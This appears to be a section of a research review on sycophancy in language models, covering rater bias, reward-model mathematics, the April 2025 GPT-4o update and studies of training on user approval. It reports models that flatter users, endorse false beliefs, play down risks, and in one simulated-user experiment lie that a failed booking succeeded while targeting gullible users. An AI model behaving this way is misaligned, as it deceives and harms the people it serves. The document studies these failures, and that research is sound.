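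A developer who trained on such ratings would have a reason to move away from the objective version, but no clear reason to make the model more sycophantic than the baseline, which already agreed with users' stated views in more than 70% of test cases. Approval seems to have stopped rising well before the model became as sycophantic as it could be.

The study does not show that anyone preferred a wrong answer. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions, but they measured approval in discussions of topics such as plastic bans, where people can reasonably disagree. They also acknowledge that their instructions changed both the assistant's tone and how readily it agreed. Users may have disliked how the objective version disagreed with them, and the low marks for respect make that a serious possibility.

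In a second experiment, 198 people received feedback on emails they had written. The final drafts did not differ significantly in quality, despite the objective version's greater independence. Even if the objective version had led to better emails, a user might have needed to see the finished email, or even the reply to it, before knowing which assistant deserved the better rating.

### Strangers who judge the answers

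All of these participants were users or were pretending to be. Supporting the conjecture would require evidence that strangers have a weaker preference for agreement when they judge the same answers. The available studies of strangers mostly examine something slightly different, such as the manner of a reply.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) varied the manner of replies while keeping their verdict the same. It used posts from the same Reddit forum and replies, some by people and some by AI models, that told the poster they were in the wrong. A model rewrote each reply to be more receptive, meaning that it acknowledged the poster's perspective and looked for common ground, without changing the verdict. 200 observers each compared five original replies with their rewrites.

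The observers rated the rewrites of human replies 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. Even when they thought the writer had behaved badly, they preferred the rewrites by 1.66 points. They also thought the writer would be more likely to listen to the gentler version.

This is good evidence that independent raters still favour kindness towards the user. The observers had nothing to gain from the reply and often disagreed with the person who would receive it. Both versions delivered the same verdict, so the observers were only preferring a considerate correction to a brusque one, which is hardly a fault in a rater. The result doesn't show that they would excuse a false belief.

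The rewrites of AI-written replies gained only 0.13 points. Isley and colleagues found that these replies were already much more receptive than the human ones, which left less to improve. Preference labels usually compare one model's answer with another's, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to how much manner influences those labels.

Raters' preference for a kind manner could still do harm indirectly. When Isley and colleagues instructed two models to be more receptive, both also judged the user's conduct more favourably. Training on labels that reward a kind manner might have the same effect, but they tested only instructions, not training.

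Their study also suggests that strangers sometimes adopt the user's point of view. When the top Reddit comment and a model had both found the writer at fault, observers disagreed with that verdict 27% of the time. Some observers presumably had different moral standards, but the writer's one-sided account, their only source of information about the dispute, may have persuaded others. A persuasive prompt may likewise win over an independent rater before they read the answers.

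Strangers can also fail to notice agreement. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had a model answer posts by distressed people in its default style, as a friend, or as a therapist. The model tended to endorse the writer's interpretation of events and opinion of the people involved when it answered as a friend. As a therapist, it also comforted the writer, but more often offered another view of the situation.

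The researchers asked 94 adults without clinical training to rate such replies and mark whether each kind of behaviour was present. By majority vote, these raters found only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both identified. They rated the friend and the therapist as about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

These strangers did not clearly reward endorsement, but they did not mark it down either. The friend and the therapist also differed in other ways, which could have offset any effect of endorsement on the ratings. Endorsement is also hard to identify, and even the two trained annotators agreed only moderately about how much of it a reply contained. It may also be justified, such as when the writer was treated unfairly. Still, independent raters can hardly correct a bias towards agreement if they often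 don't notice that a reply agrees with the writer.

### Users and strangers on the same conversation

The cleanest comparison would have users and strangers rate the same answers. Search engine researchers have done this for user satisfaction, because paying strangers to estimate it is easier than interrupting users to ask.

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, recruited 51 people to bring their own questions to what was supposed to be an AI search assistant. The assistant was really one of 25 people who looked up the answers and had been told to imitate an AI system. Users rated their satisfaction with each turn and with the whole conversation. Third parties later rated the same conversations and discussed their ratings over several rounds until they agreed.

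Chu and colleagues found that the users and the third parties agreed to some extent but also differed considerably. They cite an earlier study by Fu and colleagues in which users and crowdworkers agreed only weakly, though their ratings followed similar patterns. So strangers who try to judge on the user's behalf produce different labels from the user's own, even when nobody's feelings or beliefs are obviously at stake.

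That makes the conjecture more plausible but doesn't confirm it. We can't tell from a low rate of agreement who is more lenient, and people looking up information seldom state a false belief that the assistant could correct. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues offer a more suggestive contrast. They drew on a forum where strangers had decided that a person behaved badly, and participants who took that person's place preferred the reply that approved of the behaviour. But the strangers judged the conduct and the participants judged the reply, so this still doesn't compare the same task done from two positions.

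### Raters from the user's own group

A rater who is a stranger to the user may still resemble them in age, background or outlook, which could make the rater's labels better or worse. False beliefs are often more common in some groups than in others. Suppose again that one person in five believes that nails grow after death, but in the user's community three in five do. If believers pick the answer that agrees with this belief 80% of the time and others pick it 25% of the time, a rater from that community will pick it 58% of the time on average, compared with 36% for a rater from the general population. Matching raters to users would then bring back some of the self-agreement that independent labelling was supposed to remove.

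On the other hand, a rater from the same group may understand the user better. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* with 729 social media posts by 123 people, who marked the emotions they had expressed in their own posts. For each post, the researchers recruited three annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three who differed from the author in at least two of these.

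Annotators who resembled the author, for example in age, did slightly better at naming the author's emotions. They scored 0.32 on average, compared with 0.28 for the others, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed emotions and wrong guesses. The difference was statistically significant, but neither group did well. Five AI models averaged 0.40.

Reading emotions helps a rater decide whether a user wants comfort or correction, or is joking. But the annotators in this study never chose between two answers, and Li and colleagues did not measure sycophancy. They also matched people by demographic traits, which are a poor guide to particular beliefs. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences between answers varied widely within each country. To find out whether raters reward mistakes that they share with the user, researchers would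 have to match raters and users by belief.

Raters might favour a user out of loyalty as well as shared belief. Figure skaters gain an advantage from having a judge from their own country on the panel, though that judge presumably isn't mistaken about how they performed. A rater who recognises the user as a compatriot or fellow believer might likewise prefer the answer that takes the user's side. If their group holds a false belief, though, the same rater might be best able to tell a patronising correction from one the user would accept.

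## How does a small tilt in the labels become a sycophantic model?

If an audience makes raters choose the agreeing answer slightly more often, the finished model may agree with users slightly more often, far more often, or less often than before training. The result depends on how the reward model turns choices into scores and how hard training then pushes the language model towards high scores. Shapira and colleagues worked out the mathematics of both steps.

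### From choices to scores

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links the scores of two items to the chance that one beats the other. If answers A and B to the same prompt have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the rewards matters, and two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. The formula also works backwards, from a win rate P to the difference in reward that would produce it:

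r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of A winning. A win rate of 48% corresponds to a difference of −0.08, 55% to 0.20, and 99% to 4.60. Log-odds change steeply near 0% and 100%, so one lopsided comparison can outweigh many close ones.

In the fingernail case, the language model could write many different agreeing answers and many different corrections, and each combination makes a mixed pair. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins each pair and average them, giving more weight to answers that the model writes more often. They call the result the mixed-pair bias statistic:

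B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all mixed pairs

They prove that if raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model is trained on unlimited labels, B equals the reward tilt, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones.

Real choices may not follow the formula, which requires the log-odds of X beating Y and of Y beating Z to add up to the log-odds of X beating Z. People may, for example, judge one pair by accuracy and the next by tone. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is +0.32 but the fitted reward tilt is −0.07. They also prove that the tilt is positive whenever B is positive and large enough compared with the reward model's errors on mixed pairs.

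### From scores to behaviour

Training then looks for a language model that earns high rewards without moving too far from its starting point, the base model. In the ideal case, the solution has a simple form:

new probability of an answer = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. β sets how steeply the weight grows, and at β = 0 the probabilities stay the same.

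Here β measures optimisation pressure, so a larger β means a stronger push towards high rewards. More commonly, β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model, and a larger β means a weaker push. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk follow the common convention but call the penalty λ and divide the reward by it, so their λ of 0.1 is a β of 10 here.

Developers can also apply pressure without further training by using best-of-N selection. The language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward, so a larger N applies more pressure.

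### When agreement rises

Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement with a false belief rises exactly when agreeing is positively correlated, across the base model's answers, with the exponential weight. If every answer either agrees or corrects, the change is

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(W₁ − W₀) / Z

where p is the base model's rate of agreement, W₁ is the average weight of its agreeing answers and W₀ that of its corrections.

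The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base model almost never agrees with the false belief. Training then has few agreeing answers to reinforce, even if the reward model favours agreement. Labels from raters under pressure should therefore increase sycophancy most on questions where the base model already sometimes agrees with the false belief and sometimes doesn't.

Under weak optimization pressure, the weight e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, so the average rewards determine whether agreement rises or falls. It rises if the reward tilt is positive and falls if the tilt is negative.

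Under strong optimization pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the averages. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 1% are brilliant and have a reward of 5. The tilt is strongly positive. If the base model agrees 30% of the time, a β of 0.5 raises agreement to 39%, but a β of 2 lowers it to about 1% because the brilliant corrections outweigh all the other answers. Shapira and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the effect on agreement can change direction as optimization pressure grows.

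Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, except that an answer's rank among the base model's answers replaces its exact reward.

### A worked example with a hypothetical audience

Suppose the base model agrees with the fingernail myth 30% of the time, and that all its agreeing answers have the same reward, as do all its corrections. When nobody is watching, raters choose the agreeing answer in 48% of mixed pairs. An audience that likes agreeable answers raises this to 55%. The audience effect is hypothetical because no study has measured how much an audience changes raters' choices in mixed pairs.

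Without the audience, the reward tilt is ln(0.48 / 0.52), or −0.08. A β of 10 gives each agreeing answer a weight of e^(−0.8), or 0.45, relative to a correction. The new rate of agreement is

0.30 × 0.45 / (0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70) = 16%

With the audience, the tilt is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or +0.20, and the relative weight is e^2.0, or 7.4. Agreement becomes

0.30 × 7.4 / (0.30 × 7.4 + 0.70) = 76%

| Optimisation pressure | Agreement without the audience (48% of mixed pairs) | Agreement with the hypothetical audience (55%) |
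|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 28% | 34% |
| β = 5 | 22% | 54% |
| β = 10 | 16% | 76% |
| β = 20 | 8% | 96% |
| Best of 4 | 1% | 76% |

The labels shift by only seven percentage points, but the shift crosses 50%, so it reverses the direction of training. At a β of 10, the two models' agreement rates end up 60 points apart. If an audience preferred corrections and lowered the win rate from 48% to 41%, the same β would leave agreement at about 1%.

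In this example, best-of-4 selection depends only on which kind of answer has the higher reward. Without the audience, the system returns an agreeing answer only if all four candidates agree, which happens about 1% of the time (0.3⁴). With the audience, it returns an agreeing answer if at least one candidate agrees, which happens 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). At a win rate of 51%, best-of-4 selection would still return an agreeing answer 76% of the time, whereas a β of 10 would raise agreement only to 39%.

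Real answers differ in quality, so the rewards of agreeing and correcting answers overlap, and a tilt has much less effect on best-of-N selection. If rewards of both kinds followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a tilt of 0.20 would raise agreement under best-of-4 only from 30% to about 34%. The same spread would not change the effect of a 0.20 tilt at a β of 10, because it would multiply the average weight of both kinds of answer equally.

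The effect of a β of 10 also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, because β multiplies the reward. Developers may change that scale before training.

### Why winning most comparisons is not enough

In the worked example, a majority preference for agreement produced a positive tilt because all agreeing answers were equally good. When agreeing answers differ in quality, raters can prefer agreement in most mixed pairs and still produce a negative tilt.

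Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers about fingernails are plausible and win 60% of their comparisons with corrections. The tenth is so gushing or absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Overall, agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons. The log-odds are +0.41 for the plausible answers and −4.60 for the absurd ones, with a weighted average of −0.09, so the reward model gives agreeing answers a lower average score than corrections even though raters usually chose them. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the majority for agreement is, provided the few bad answers win rarely enough.

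This offers little protection against sycophancy, however, because training can drop the absurd answers and keep the plausible ones. With a base rate of 30%, agreement in this example falls only when β is very small. It rises to 37% at a β of 1 and to 96% at a β of 10. A developer who checked only the average reward would find a reassuring negative tilt and could still end up with a sycophantic model.

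The example also affects how to read an audit of labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' win–loss margins count each comparison once, whether many raters judging that pair would split almost evenly or nearly all prefer the same response. The margins are a reasonable first indication of whether raters favour agreement, but they don't determine the reward tilt.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

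Raters make mistakes for many individual reasons, such as misreading an answer or being tired. If these errors are independent and favour agreement as often as correction, they tend to cancel. With 100 labels on mixed pairs, the measured win rate typically differs from the true one by about 5 percentage points. The typical error falls to 0.5 points with 10,000 labels and 0.05 points with a million.

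If an audience makes every rater seven percentage points more likely to choose the agreeing response, that bias will still be seven points after a million labels. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of the biased rate more precise.

Careless clicking doesn't cancel out completely. If every rater chose at random half the time, a true win rate of 48% would become 49%, which weakens the preference for corrections but can't reverse it. Reward models also remain fairly accurate when many of their training labels are random. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84% to 76% when half the training labels were random.

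An audience can matter even if it affects only some raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with stress at work. If a fifth of the labels come from affected raters, and stress raises those raters' chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by 15 points, the overall rate rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% adds only 0.12 to the difference in reward. But with the base rate of 30% and β of 10 from the worked example, that addition would nearly double agreement, to 59%. Their numbers are illustrative, and they present the stress effect as a hypothesis to test.

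They distinguish this shared shift from correlation between raters, which is a separate problem. Raters at the same firm may make similar errors because they have the same supervisor or the same training. Their labels then contain less independent information than their number suggests. For raters in groups of n, whose judgements have a correlation of ρ within the group, the effective number is

effective number = actual number / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

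A workforce of 1,000 people in groups of 200, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 within each group, provides as much independent information as about 48 people. If all 1,000 formed a single group, the figure would be about ten. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on committees of problem-solvers, shows that such a group of any size is never worth more than 1/ρ independent voters. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives that uncertainty likewise stops shrinking as voters are added.

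Correlation has been easier to measure among AI judges than among people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.2 among ten AI judges, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk know of no direct measurement of this correlation among human feedback raters.

If the pressure differs between workplaces, raters in the same workplace would lean the same way and their labels would be correlated, but this correlation would not appear if the pressure were equally strong everywhere.

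Asking several people to judge each pair doesn't solve this, and can make it worse. Majority voting removes errors particular to individual raters, so the pressure they share has more effect on the final label. Suppose five raters judge each mixed pair independently, and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. If each rater has a 48% chance of picking the agreeing answer, the majority has a 46% chance. If the hypothetical audience raises each rater's chance to 55%, the majority's chance rises to 59%. At a β of 10, agreement would then reach 95% instead of 76%.

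### Do real reward models favour agreement?

The theory gives the conditions for amplification, but finding out how often reward models meet them requires measurement. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models trained on human comparisons, using factual questions with a user's doubt or mistaken belief added. In one version, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure. In another, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

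For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to correct the user. Three reward models scored all 128. The answers that agreed with the user received a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user had challenged the first answer. This share was similar across the reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

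The reward favoured correction on most prompts, but favouring a known falsehood on a third of questions is still a serious fault.

The different instructions may have caused part of the tilt. An answer written to support the user probably sounds more encouraging and less hedged, and a reward model may favour that style whether or not the answer is true. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or for how positive the answers sounded. They also used fixed phrases to write the users' mistakes into the prompts, whereas real users express false beliefs in many ways, often without saying that they are guessing.

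In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including one that led a public ranking at the time. They added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the reward model gave that answer the higher score. They used only questions that the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, so an inability to identify the correct answer cannot explain the errors.

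| Reward model | Agreed with the user's wrong answer | Agreed with the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Even the best of the five models favoured the user's wrong answer about 24% of the time. Judging by the right-hand column, not all of this is deference. DeBERTa, an older model, switched away from a correct answer in about 40% of cases when the user had suggested that answer, so any suggestion seems to disrupt its scores. AllenAI-Llama-8B's behaviour fits sycophancy better, since it accepted nearly all of the user's right answers and most of the wrong ones.

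Neither study traced the bias to the raters. A reward model might score agreement higher because raters preferred it, or because answers in its training data that agreed with the user happened to be better in other ways. The bias could also come from the language model that the reward model starts from, which may already associate an answer in the user's message with a correct reply.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on the same answers. The study used a language model to write more sycophantic versions of answers to 100 questions that expressed an opinion. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time. Four reward models did so at a similar rate, although they often disagreed with people on individual pairs. AI models used directly as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

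This gives no sign that learning from labels by itself amplifies a preference for flattery, at least in these four reward models. It also suggests that developers who replace human raters with AI judges to escape social pressure may get more sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) found a similar problem in labels from Google's Gemma model. Gemma chose between answers guided by Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which discourage sycophancy, but the reward model that best fitted its choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

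### Does optimisation amplify the tilt?

Shapira and colleagues tested their main prediction by dividing the prompts by the sign of the tilt and using the same reward model for best-of-N selection. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative tilt.

The same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers, so some agreement between the measured tilt and the selections was almost inevitable. But a different language model wrote the answers for the second step, without instructions to agree with the user or correct them. The test shows that the tilt measured on artificial answers carries over to ordinary ones.

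They also compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning, and found it more sycophantic afterwards. This increase is harder to interpret because most prompts had a negative tilt, which might be expected to reduce sycophancy. The positive tilts may have been larger, or the training may have used a reward model with different preferences.

The theory assumes ideal training, with a reward model that has unlimited labels and a language model that reaches the exact optimum. Real training stops early, and a real language model can't adjust the probability of each answer separately. Shapira and colleagues note that these differences could change the size of the effect, and perhaps other aspects of it.

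Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models using AI judges in place of human raters. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained one small Llama model under a rubric that emphasised it and another under a rubric that suppressed it. Under the rubric that emphasised social harmony, for instance, the judge was to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong about the facts.

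| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement under the emphasising rubrics (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

The gap grew throughout training, as the theory predicts for a judge that favours agreement. After 1,000 steps, all 20 emphasising rubrics had produced more inappropriate agreement than their counterparts. But the average gap was only 3 points, far below the 60 in the worked example, even though some of these rubrics were almost explicit requests for agreement. A thousand steps may be too few to approach the optimum. Because the researchers had selected the values for this purpose, the result shows that amplification can happen, but not how common it is. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

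### Sycophancy without biased raters

A sycophantic model is weak evidence that its raters were biased, because the behaviour can have other sources. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. Their three benchmarks measured whether a model drops a correct answer under pushback, shares the user's opinions, and protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

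Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Sycophancy scores after the earlier stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, were at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

That is good evidence against blaming preference training for all sycophancy, but it is weaker evidence about human raters than the title suggests. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) write in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came from AI judges or automatic rules. The example answers might also contain some indirect human influence. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models wrote many of them, and that those models had themselves been through preference training.

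The two studies got different results for OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it in various ways that it was wrong. It gave in 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues found an increase of only about 3 points, but they used a tougher test with a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the model had already given in about 60% of the time before preference training. For Tülu 3, both studies found that preference training slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy.

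The jump in OLMo 3 is surprising because its preference data contained no overt examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the examples were conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of those conversations. For about half the data, the developers labelled a large model's answer as better than a small model's without anyone comparing the two.

The large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to pushback. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, it gave in 0.6% of the time. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy explained about three quarters of the variation in the result.

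A language model can apparently pick up sycophancy without mixed pairs, from the general character of the preferred answers, even when those answers are about something else. Human raters could therefore cause sycophancy without being biased towards agreement. For example, Arena's voters may choose the more capable model for good reasons, and a model trained on their votes might also pick up the chosen model's readiness to give in.

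## What happened when live user approval was used for training?

ChatGPT and similar products let users give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A user who clicks one is judging an answer to their own prompt, so the rater and the immediate audience are the same person. If training on these clicks makes a model sycophantic, that shows what a model learns when the audience does the rating, but not that raters give in to an audience.

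### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

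OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

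OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who tested the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically warn of sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

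The trial with users was a poor check on this change. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which is much the same information the new reward contained, so a model that had learned to please users would probably pass.

### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

The two accounts show that the model became more sycophantic, that thumbs data had entered the reward, and that the tests missed the problem, but they do not show that the thumbs data caused it. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

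The first account was more definite and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account describes a version trained with all the other changes but without the thumbs reward, which would be needed to test the explanation.

The explanation is at least plausible, because a small change in the weights of two rewards can change which answers score higher overall. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary reward scores answers that correct the user 0.2 higher than answers that agree, while the thumbs reward scores agreeing answers 0.6 higher. If the thumbs reward makes up a fifth of the total, correcting answers still score 0.04 higher overall. If it makes up a third, agreeing answers score about 0.07 higher.

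Most of the remedies OpenAI announced concerned testing. It promised to add sycophancy tests before launches and to hold back a model over problems such as deception or personality, even when the only evidence was its staff's judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates. OpenAI said it would revise how it collected and used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

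### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta compared models trained with and without a reward for user approval in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Their measure of approval was the "Love" reaction, a heart that people can attach to a message from Meta's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the prediction carried alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

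| Weight on hearts | Hearts received, compared with no weight | Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The smaller increase in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%. The larger increase is far more than chance would explain. The helpfulness scores came from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons.

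Replies became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. This happened because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

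Because users were randomly assigned, this study gives much stronger evidence than OpenAI's account does that rewarding live approval changes a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because Han and colleagues did not measure it and a cheerful reply can still correct the user. But the reward for hearts sometimes penalised justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request.

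### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used other language models to play the users, because a company could hardly let a model learn to harm real customers as an experiment. They started with a small Llama model that had already had safety training. In each round, it held conversations with the simulated users, who reacted to it, and the researchers trained it on the conversations that received especially good or bad feedback. The training method works with individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and doesn't need pairs of answers to compare.

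| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim that it had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Good short-term experiences after choosing the harmful option | To play down the risks so that more of them chose it |
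| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking case, users rewarded the model's lie because they could not see that the booking tool had returned an error, so the model did not need to flatter them.

The researchers built these users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would do so. But a model may learn to behave badly even if very few users reward it. In a version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions originally hinted that these users were gullible or dependent, but the result held without such hints.

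A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues point out that this protection is missing when annotators rate their own conversations, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, because the conversation reveals something about them. Training on such ratings might therefore teach a model to tell which users want agreement, as well as making agreement more rewarding on average.

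The researchers mixed examples from safety datasets into the training, up to 75% of the total, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The model did score better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was. Even without the safety data, those tests often barely detected the change in behaviour, and they did not detect it at all when only 2% of users could be swayed.

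Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but not reliably. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by questioning their choice of destination. The screening model was less likely to catch this behavior.

### What Claude users approve of

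Evidence from real conversations is less dramatic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that risked giving people false beliefs, or in which people handed moral judgements or important personal decisions to the model. Elsewhere in the study, they describe worrying cases, including replies that emphatically confirmed a user's belief that they were being persecuted.

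Users approved of conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind more often than of the average conversation. Approval was also above average when the text suggested that a user had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it.

These comparisons do not prove that users approved because of the risky content. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and the researchers could not see how the same person would have rated a franker reply. People who confide in a chatbot might rate it generously whatever it says.

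A developer's reward model does not necessarily favour the answers users approve of. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested one trained in Anthropic's style to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. Selecting more strongly for reward neither increased nor reduced Claude's tendency to take over much, so the reward model did not show the preference for such answers seen in users' thumbs ratings.

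### Who votes on a public leaderboard, and for what

Developers also compete for the approval of visitors to public leaderboards. Anyone can vote on Arena, and voters see the models' names only after voting, so they cannot favour a brand. But the public voting records contain little information about the voters. The log that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* includes the language of the prompt and a code based on each voter's network address, but not the voter's age, occupation or expertise.

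*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova et al., 2026) found that a model's rank could shift substantially from one age group to another. A leaderboard whose voters are mostly of one age would not show these differences.

Voters' standards also change. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million votes on models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and individual voters became harsher too. But in 2024, the stronger model kept winning the same share of the votes that named a winner. Thumbs ratings resemble the votes that rejected both answers, because they judge an answer on its own. If the same drift affects them, a developer who combines thumbs ratings from different years is mixing different standards.

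Votes depend on tone as well as correctness. For *Sentiment Control*, Arena used an AI model to classify the tone of answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suspects that some of the very negative answers were replies to people who had asked the model to make fun of them.

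Presentation also affects votes. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 French-language votes on Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. After accounting for which models wrote the answers and for several other features, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% better odds of winning, enough to turn an even chance into about 53%. A more varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17%.

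Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. It did not clearly bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability, so some of these features may be signs of a good answer. The same may be true of tone in Arena's figures.

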